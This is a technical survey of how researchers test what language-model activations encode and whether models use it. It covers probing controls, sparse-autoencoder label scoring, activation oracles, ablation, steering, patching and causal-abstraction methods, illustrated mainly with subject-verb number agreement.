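Random labels do little to rule out the possibility that the model stores only a list of the words so far and the probe works out what they imply. Such a probe exploits regularities that random labels would destroy, so it would fail the control task, and its high selectivity would look like evidence that the model had worked out the implication itself. The problem arises for any state of affairs that a text implies without mentioning, such as the board position after a series of Othello moves.

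Jin and Rinard (2023) tested for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the training text gave five starting grids and the final grid the program produced from each, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

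Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict, from the model's activations as it wrote each command, the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes did fairly well, but the activations might have held only a list of commands, which the probes learned to execute. So Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. In one altered language, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, which they call adversarial, every command gets a new meaning; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

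| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

(Scores combine the accuracies, in per cent, for position, direction and obstacles.)

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a list. The drop is largest when all the meanings change, but this comparison isn't quite fair because four of the five commands turn the robot in the adversarial language, compared with two in the original. A probe working from a bare list would have more turns to track, and might do worse for that reason alone.

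The swapped language avoids this problem because it is nearly a mirror image of the original. The drop is only about 2 points for probes with hidden layers, but it grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. Early in training, when the model wrote much the same program whatever the examples were, the probes also scored high, but they did no better on the original meanings than on the swapped ones. The control should give this result when the probe is working out the meanings itself. Even if the model does track the robot, the drop should be small, because a probe can often get the mirrored path by reflecting the real one.

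The experiment is good evidence that the model stores more than commands. It doesn't show how much of the 79.1 is due to the model, and the 76.1 for thoroughly scrambled meanings shows how much a probe with two hidden layers can compute.

### Labels for features nobody asked for

A probe tests for a property the researcher has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces candidate features that someone must then interpret. The autoencoder is a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, trained to rebuild each activation using only a few of its hidden units. The autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) have 64 hidden units for each number in the activation, or about 131,000 for pythia-1b, and rebuild each activation from 32 of them.

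People can't label 131,000 features by hand, so researchers usually use another language model. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active and prompt the model to describe what these have in common. To score the description, they give a model passages with some tokens marked. The feature was active on only some of the marked tokens, and the model has to identify which ones using only the description. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active.

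Heap and colleagues applied the untrained-model test to this procedure. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores did fall close to chance when they replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

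A likely explanation is that the features of a random network are simple. They tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, so a label naming those tokens would be accurate and score well even though the network had learned nothing. In the later layers, features of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, and they cite earlier work in which scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

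A good label score is therefore about as strong evidence as a good probe score without controls. For a feature labelled "plural noun", like those Solinsky and Pakhomov report, the evidence would be stronger if the feature were active on many different plural nouns, including irregular ones like "children", and if an autoencoder trained on a randomised copy of the model produced no similar feature.

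### Decoders that answer in sentences

Some recent decoders describe activations in ordinary language instead of assigning fixed labels. This approach began in 2024 with LatentQA, which uses a language model to answer questions about activations. Researchers used it for narrow purposes, such as identifying a model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation) or what it had inferred about its user. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the approach into a general-purpose tool. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as part of its input. For example, one could give it the activation at the word "children" from layer 10 of pythia-1b and ask, "Is the subject singular or plural?"

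According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training combines questions and answers from LatentQA, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after the place where the activations came from. The prediction task teaches the oracle to recover text from activations, and the oracle can then infer meaning from that text that the activations don't contain. If it recovers "The man with the children", it can answer "singular" using the English it has already learned, even if the activation held only a record of the words. The paper calls this the text-inversion confound. Ordinary probes have a similar problem when they learn the task themselves, but the oracle has learned English before the experiment begins.

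The same work reports that oracles hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that an answer is faithful to the activation. To partly alleviate these problems, it proposes better training conversations, a stronger injected signal and activations from several layers and positions at once. Activations from several positions may make the answers more accurate, but presumably also make it easier to reconstruct the text.

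The most convincing way to test an oracle is to ask it for information that the text doesn't contain. *Activation Oracles* includes such tests, using models that acquired information through fine-tuning and never state it in the context. Recovering the text would not give the oracle the answer, although it might still guess. In contrast, an oracle that recovered the text could work out whether a subject is singular or plural. For claims about grammar, an oracle is therefore best used to suggest hypotheses, which a small probe with proper controls can then test.

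### What a passed test permits one to say

Suppose a linear probe on layer 10 has a loss of 0.2 bits on new nouns in both word orders, and does far worse with random labels and on an untrained copy of pythia-1b. The researcher may then say:

In English sentences with one prepositional phrase, the layer 10 activations at the last token before the verb carry at least 0.8 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A linear classifier can read this information, largely as a result of the language model's training.

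This is more than Harding's information criterion requires, which is only that some probe succeeds on held-out inputs. She uses the controls to choose probes for testing whether the downstream system uses the information. Such a probe should plausibly read the activation the way that system does, and one that succeeds by brute memorisation is a poor stand-in if the layers above don't work that way. A linear probe may be too strict, because layers 11 to 16 are not linear and might read number in a form that the probe would miss.

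The probe can suggest where to look, but it does not yet show that the model uses the information. Harding notes that powerful probes succeed at many layers of a model, whereas restricted ones often succeed only in a run of intermediate layers, where the information is easier to extract. Those layers are the natural place to intervene first, though she leaves it to experiments to determine whether the model uses the information there.

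## Testing whether the model uses the information

Layer 10 of pythia-1b could carry 0.8 bits about the subject's number without layers 11 to 16 using that information. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, where they stay after their last use unless a later layer cancels them. The subject's number might also be there for another purpose, such as choosing between "he" and "they" in the next sentence. Or it might be part of other information the model uses. For example, a probe can predict that the subject is singular from an activation that identifies it as "man", whether or not any layer uses its number.

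BERT contains information that it doesn't use to predict words, at least in its last layer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on that layer's activations to recognise words that begin a phrase. The probe was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information from the activations did not make BERT's word predictions worse. BERT chose the right word 94.0% of the time before the removal and 94.2% after.

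To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher can erase that information, change it to another value, swap in an activation from another input, or steer the model along a chosen direction.

### What a clean intervention would do

According to Harding, a system uses the information about a property Z in an activation h(s) if its output gets worse when someone reduces that information and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. She makes reducing the information and leaving the rest unchanged two conditions on an intervention *a*, which replaces h(s) with a(h(s)).

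The ablate condition concerns the information to be reduced. For every successful probe g_Z that could plausibly stand in for layers 11 to 16, the intervention must satisfy

H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

H is again entropy, which here measures the uncertainty in the probe's answer. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 95% before the intervention and 60% after it, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. The condition covers every plausible probe because the upper layers might read grammatical number from a direction that one particular probe doesn't use. An intervention that raised only that probe's entropy could then leave the output the same even though the model uses the information.

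The control condition protects everything else. For every other property Y and every plausible probe g_Y for it,

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

In words, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's answers before and after the intervention must be close to zero.

Harding illustrates why this matters with an example in which BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher erases number from the activation and predicts that "waves" and "wave" will become about equally probable, and they do. Unknown to her, the intervention has also destroyed BERT's information about which word depends on which (the parse). A model without information about which noun is the subject might give the two verb forms similar probabilities even with its number information intact, so the result no longer supports her claim. This can happen even if the two properties are uncorrelated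 in English, because the same 768 numbers carry both.

No experiment can check every probe and every property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property, as a sample of the possible probes, and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations. For the claim about layer 10, those would include the parse, the number of the nearest noun and the tense. Some side effects are unavoidable, so she also suggests comparing them with those of random changes of the same size.

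### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from every activation, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned activations to BERT's output step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

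| Property erased from BERT's last layer | Directions removed (of 768) | Words right, intact (%) | After erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
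| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest positive result is for the 12 parts of speech, where erasure did far more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the model and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3%. Retraining accounts for some of that, but the recovery suggests that the predictions had suffered because the tags were missing. They conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 directions destroys most of the model's accuracy whichever directions are chosen, and giving the relations back raised accuracy to only 73.8%.

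In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before anything was erased. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random removal. Accuracy was now slightly lower after erasing phrase ends (56.2%) than after random removal (57.3%), and erasing phrase boundaries did more harm in the middle layers than elsewhere. A finding that information is "idle" therefore applies only to the layer and task tested. The effect of erasure also varied widely between kinds of words. Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

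Harding points out that this kind of erasure can fail both of her conditions. It removes only what linear probes can find, and a non-linear probe can still recover the property. It also removes whole directions, along with whatever they contribute to other properties.

### Pushing a property to another value

In *Under the Hood*, published two years before the *Amnesic Probing* experiments, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) changed number information instead of erasing it. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Their probes showed that when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, its number information was often corrupted at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

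They therefore stopped the network just after the subject and used a probe to predict whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. They adjusted the activations slightly to bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer, then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the adjustment, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Accuracy over the whole test rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, where word meanings can't help, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. An improvement is in one way better evidence than a decline, because indiscriminate damage is unlikely to make a network more accurate.

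Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed a different property: whether a word is inside a relative clause, which helps determine the noun a verb should agree with. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the blank as part of the clause, the verb should agree with "officers" and be "are".

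They found eight directions w in BERT's activations that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the sentences they used for this were in the past tense, where most English verbs don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode number itself. They then split each activation into a part h_N that has no component along the eight directions and a part along each direction. For directions of length 1, their formula for marking the blank as inside the clause reduces to

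h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign marks it as outside. The number α, set to 4, controls the strength of the change.

On sentences where the two nouns differ in number, BERT's original probability of error was 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Marking the blank as inside the clause raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7 of 12. Marking the blank as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error. However, 8% leaves little room for improvement, and on sentences BERT had originally got wrong, marking the blank as outside lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points.

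The study is persuasive because of when its interventions had an effect and when they didn't. Changing the eight directions made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and changing random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. Probes found the clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers (5 to 8) affected agreement as English grammar predicts.

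### Swapping in an activation from another input

An interchange intervention, or patch, takes its new value from the model itself. Suppose pythia-1b's preference for "waves" over "wave", measured as a difference in log probability, is +3 after "The man with the children" and −1 after "The men with the children". (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A researcher runs the model on the altered sentence, with "men", but replaces the layer 10 activation above "children" with the one from the original sentence. The preference is now +2. The patch has restored this share of the original preference:

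(2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Changing "man" to "men" has a total effect of 4 on the preference. Three of those 4 units are the indirect effect, which passes through the patched activation. The other unit is the direct effect, which reaches the verb by some route that avoids the activation. For example, attention heads in the upper layers might read the grammatical number directly from the residual stream at "men".

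Patching layer 10 could change the verb without layers 11 to 16 responding to the patch, because the residual stream carries the layer 10 activation to the output step along with everything those layers add. A researcher can check by patching layer 10 while holding the contributions of layers 11 to 16 at their values from the unpatched run. If the whole effect remains, the claim that those layers use the information is wrong, and the layer 10 activation probably already determines the verb. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found an effect that passed through an intermediate feature. Changing a plural feature on "dogs" in "the dogs that the woman sees" changed a last-layer feature at "sees" that helps to select plural verbs.

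An activation can also restore a preference without being necessary for it. Suppose the researcher now reverses the patch, putting the "men" activation into the run on "The man with the children", and the preference falls only from +3 to +2. She has removed a quarter of the total effect, though the first patch restored three quarters. This could happen if the upper layers favoured "waves" whenever either the layer 10 activation or the stream above the subject indicated a singular. The activation would then be sufficient for most of the preference but not necessary for it, which she could find out only by running both patches.

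Swaps come close to satisfying the control condition when the two inputs differ in only one property, as they nearly do here. Harding notes that such pairs are hard to construct for most properties, and that a swap assumes the model represented the second input correctly. If the model had represented "men" as singular, the patch would insert a singular representation and might not change the output.

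### Steering, and the evidence from newer models

Steering changes activations along a chosen direction, often while the model generates text. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), researchers steered Llama-3-8B on pairs such as "The parent near the cars was" and "The parents near the cars were". They set one sparse autoencoder feature to a multiple of the highest value it had reached in their data. To limit side effects, they intervened only at the last token and preserved the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

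Successful steering shows that the downstream system responds to a direction, but the model may not normally use that direction for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they raised it at the end of prompts like "The dogs that the cat sees". It seemed to carry the subject's number to the verb. But without intervention, the feature's value depended on the number of the noun inside the clause ("cat"), not the subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it for this kind of agreement. They now also require a candidate feature to take clearly different values for singular and plural subjects without intervention.

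Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, combines steering with tests of necessity and sufficiency in six models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. He looked for directions along which the activation above the last token varies a lot and to which the choice between "is/was" and "are/were" is sensitive. In each model, one direction, or axis, stood out. He then kept only this axis, removed it, or flipped it. The scores below, for four of the six models, give the chance that a model leans further towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the preference is always reversed.

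| Model | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

At the chosen layer, the axis is both sufficient and necessary for agreement. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping it lowered one model's probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Removing the axis gives scores well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the prompts pair each subject with a noun of the opposite number, and a model without the subject's number makes the verb agree with that noun instead. This would also explain why the models do better with the axis alone than when intact.

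Schiffman also flipped the axis while the models wrote freely, and GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". The errors extended to "has" and "have", which he had not used to find the axis, and he takes this as a sign that the axis encodes grammatical number in general. That goes a little too far, because he found the axis very late in each model, at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1 and at the last layer in Gemma-2. A state that close to the output would produce the same errors if it meant only "a plural verb comes next".

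### False negatives and false positives

If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use what the researcher removed. Other components may already have been doing the same job, or later layers may make up for the loss. Elazar and colleagues tested for such recovery by erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers above. When the input words were not masked and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Attention may have brought the information back from other positions, or the erasure may have left a non-linear trace that later layers turned back into a form linear probes can read.

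Schiffman found a false negative of this kind in a harder task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". In all six models, he found a group of 7 to 21 directions above the last token that was sufficient for the right answer. Flipping these directions made the models choose the wrong name almost every time, but removing them left scores between 0.80 and 1. When he removed directions both there and above the second "John", scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.69. A researcher who had only removed the directions above the last token might have concluded that they didn't matter. Flipping can reveal an effect that removal misses, presumably because a backup can replace missing information more easily than it can override wrong information.

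An intervention can produce a false positive by damaging more than the information it targets, as in Harding's example of the wrecked parse. Removing random directions for comparison is a partial safeguard. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments show why it is needed, since even random changes noticeably affected agreement in smaller versions of BERT. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. It keeps the same sentences but chooses arbitrary words for the intervention to promote. An intervention specific to agreement should not carry over to these words. An intervention can also produce a false positive by pushing an activation so far outside its normal range that the upper layers behave strangely.

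### What the tester has to choose

To test the claim about pythia-1b, a researcher first has to decide what to swap. Swapping the whole layer 10 activation changes its number information, but also everything else that differs between the two sentences. Swapping a single direction changes less unrelated information but may miss number information stored elsewhere. It makes sense to do both, then repeat the test with the stream above the subject also swapped, in case the model uses that stream as a backup.

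The effect to expect from erasing number depends partly on how the model encodes it. Harding's prediction that "waves" and "wave" become equally probable fits a model that marks both singular and plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov believe Pythia-70m marks only plurals, and they did find it easier to make plural prompts behave like singular ones, by lowering a plural feature, than the reverse. In such a model, erasure should turn "the men wave" into "the men waves" and leave "the man waves" unchanged. A researcher who erased number only from singular subjects would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

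The test sentences should include some where the intervention ought to change the verb and some where it ought not to, and the model's original preferences should leave room for change. The sentences should also vary in structure. One feature in Pythia-70m helps to produce plural verbs only when other words stand between the subject and the verb, so a test on "The men wave" would miss it. Shortcuts can also miss features. To save computing time, Solinsky and Pakhomov picked out promising features using gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change. In one type of sentence, they found only one of three plural features this way, though full-sized interventions showed that the other two also had strong effects.

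The output measure also needs care. "Is" and "are" also introduce forms like "is waving", and "has" and "have" introduce forms like "has waved", so a test with one of these pairs could confuse number with tense or aspect. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore combine 367 pairs of verb forms, taking ln P(singular form) − ln P(plural form) for each. They give less weight to verbs the model is unlikely to produce. They also build part of the control condition into the measure by lowering the score if the intervention changes the verb's overall probability or the probability of non-verbs. Log probabilities are also more sensitive than accuracy, which would not change if an intervention lowered the preference for "waves" from +3 to +0.5.

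## Testing a hypothesis about the whole computation

If swapping one internal state turns "waves" into "wave", that state affects the verb. A full explanation of agreement involves several states and the relations between them. For example, pythia-1b might find the subject, store its number and then pick the matching verb form. A researcher can test this whole algorithm by checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

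The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network follows an algorithm that adds the first two numbers to get a sum S, then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it has S = 9. Changing S to 9 on the input 1, 3, 5 makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14.

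Suppose a researcher thinks a certain hidden unit holds S. She runs the network on 1, 3, 5 (the base input) but sets this unit to the value it has on 4, 5, 6 (the source input). If she is right, the network should also output 14. An intervention that merely damaged the network would probably produce a wrong number, but there would be no reason to expect 14.

### The condition and the score

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

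τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level algorithm. Each consists of variables and rules for computing them. L_i is the network under an intervention i, such as fixing the value of a hidden unit. Run computes the values of all the variables. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into the matching intervention on the algorithm.

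The researcher computes the left side by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. She computes the right side by translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers. Choosing an input counts as an intervention because it fixes the input variables, so the condition also requires the network to behave correctly on ordinary inputs.

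In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and the researcher ignores any units left over. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that many other methods are special cases of this framework. For example, patching a single state tests an algorithm with three variables in a chain: the input, the state and the output.

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

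IIA = (interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all interchange interventions tested)

With n inputs and one source for each base, there are n² possible tests. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA is stricter when the inputs differ, and a network can have perfect accuracy but a lower IIA.

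### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is 1 if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. With objects written as 0 and 1, the input (0,1,1,0) gives 1 because neither pair matches, while (0,0,0,1) gives 0 because only the first pair does.

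The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the items in the first pair are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The network has four units in its first hidden layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and q does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

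y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of y = 0 counts as the answer 1, and any positive y counts as the answer 0. (Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two output weights as 0.99, but the network works only if they are −0.99, the sign they have in *Causal Abstraction*. With +0.99, the input (0,1,0,1) would give y = 1.98 and so the wrong answer.)

The hypothesis maps B₁ to the units h₁ and h₂ together, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄. One test uses (0,0,0,1) as the base and (0,1,0,0) as the source. On the base, p = 0 and q = 1, so y = 0.01 and the network's answer is 0, the same as the algorithm's. On the source, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and copying both values into the base run makes p = 1. Now |p − q| = 0, so y = 0 and the network's answer is 1. In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to 0, which matches B₂, so C is also 1 and the test succeeds.

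Suppose the researcher had mapped B₁ to h₁ alone. The base is still (0,0,0,1).

| Units swapped | Source | h₁, h₂ after the swap | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | (0,1,0,0) | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ only | (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ only | (0,1,0,0) | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong mapping passes with one source and fails with the other, because h₁ responds to an unequal pair only if the larger number comes first. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. The right mapping passes on all 256, and the wrong one passes on 176, an IIA of 69%. A swap with no effect on the network would score 50%, since half the sources have the same value of B₁ as the base. The wrong mapping's IIA is therefore only 19 points above what a useless mapping would score, and researchers should always report that baseline.

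The choice of sources matters just as much in a language model. The subject's number and the first noun's number differ only in sources like "Behind the children the man", where the subject is singular and the first noun is plural. Swapping in the subject's number from this source should produce "waves", while swapping in the first noun's number should produce "wave".

### Variables spread over many units

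The network above is handmade, with a separate pair of units for each variable. Training usually produces networks in which each unit contributes to several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this is a problem with a tiny network for "and". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

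h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If h₁ holds the first input, then replacing its value on the base input (0,1) with its value on the source input (1,1) should change the output to "true". The replacement changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

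The test fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them. If the researcher rotates the hidden activation back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly x₁ and its second is x₂. She can then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The hidden layer does encode the variable, but along a direction that runs across both units.

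Nobody could guess the right rotation for an activation of 2,048 numbers, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates to give each variable. For each base and source, the method rotates both activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. For a single variable, the new activation is

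h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace (the set of directions) assigned to the variable, and I − P keeps the rest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the task with two pairs until it made no mistakes. When they mapped the variables to whole units, the best IIA they found by brute-force search was 0.60. DAS reached 1.00 in the first hidden layer, at most 0.67 in the second, and close to chance in the third, so the two comparisons can be swapped only early in the network. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples that trained the rotation, so they are biased somewhat upward. As a check, the researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise IIA in small ones, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were far wider than their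 input.

Even a perfect IIA does not establish what the state stores. A state could pass the test for "this pair is equal" by storing both objects, because swapping both objects also swaps whether they are equal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore searched inside the subspace for a smaller one that held only the identity of the first object. In the equality network, no such subspace did better than chance, which suggests that the network stores the relation itself.

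They got the opposite result with a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found both with an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for "taxi implies car" split almost perfectly into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could compute. Similarly, a state that passes every test for representing "singular" might instead store the identity of the noun, such as "man".

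### Four ways to check a price

Until 2023, researchers had used these methods only on small models trained for the task being studied. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied them to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions in general. Alpaca's task was to say "yes" only if an amount fell between two prices. If the prices were $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer was "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

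They wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched the model for the variables of each one. Their version of DAS also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

| Algorithm | Variable to find | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower price | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
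| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Whole range | The two prices as a single unit | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

All four algorithms give the same answer to every question, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, but interventions can. Suppose the base has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and an amount of 1.00, and the source has an amount above its lower price. Replacing the base's value for "above the lower price" with the source's should change the base's answer from "no" to "yes", because 1.00 is already below 6.00. Swapping the midpoint has a different predicted effect, which depends on the source's prices.

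The two successful algorithms can both be true of the same model, because the lower-bound algorithm is the both-bounds algorithm with one variable left out. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than the evidence for these two, since a low score can also mean that the search failed, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that the mapping still worked when they changed the inputs and the instructions, which is a good reason to think it reflects something general in Alpaca.

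### Beliefs

The same approach extends to what the characters in a story believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that models track these beliefs with lookbacks, which retrieve information from earlier in the text when the model needs it. Geiger, Harding and Icard group this work with research on entity binding (which name goes with which country, for example) and note that such research uses linear maps like those of DAS to look for variables.

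Suppose that in a story, Anna replaces the coffee in a cup with tea while Ben is out of the room, so Ben still thinks the cup holds coffee. An algorithm for tracking beliefs needs one variable for the contents of the cup and another for Ben's belief about them. If the model uses this algorithm, then swapping in its representation of Ben's belief from a story in which he thinks the cup holds milk should make it answer "milk" when asked what Ben thinks is in the cup. It should still answer "tea" when asked what is in the cup. A model that relied on a surface pattern in false-belief stories might also answer both questions correctly before the swap, but there would be no reason to expect the swap to change only one answer.

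### Comparing the methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark of four tasks and five models for comparing methods. In its causal-variable track, a researcher submits a location in the model and a function that rewrites the activation there in new coordinates. The benchmark then swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable and scores the output. DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find meaningful units, but their features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

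*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reprints the benchmark's scores next to those of its own method. The table gives the IIA, in per cent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The first two variables come from multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The third is the carry in two-digit addition, such as the 1 that moves to the tens column in 47 + 28.

| What the intervention swaps | Letter of the answer | Position of the right option | Carry |
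|---|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 31 | 33 | 26 |
| The whole activation | 100 | 68 | 45 |
| Selected neurons | 100 | 73 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 99 | 65 | 55 |
| A subspace found by DAS | 100 | 91 | 65 |
| A subspace found by Muratore and Mathis | 100 | 91 | 64 |

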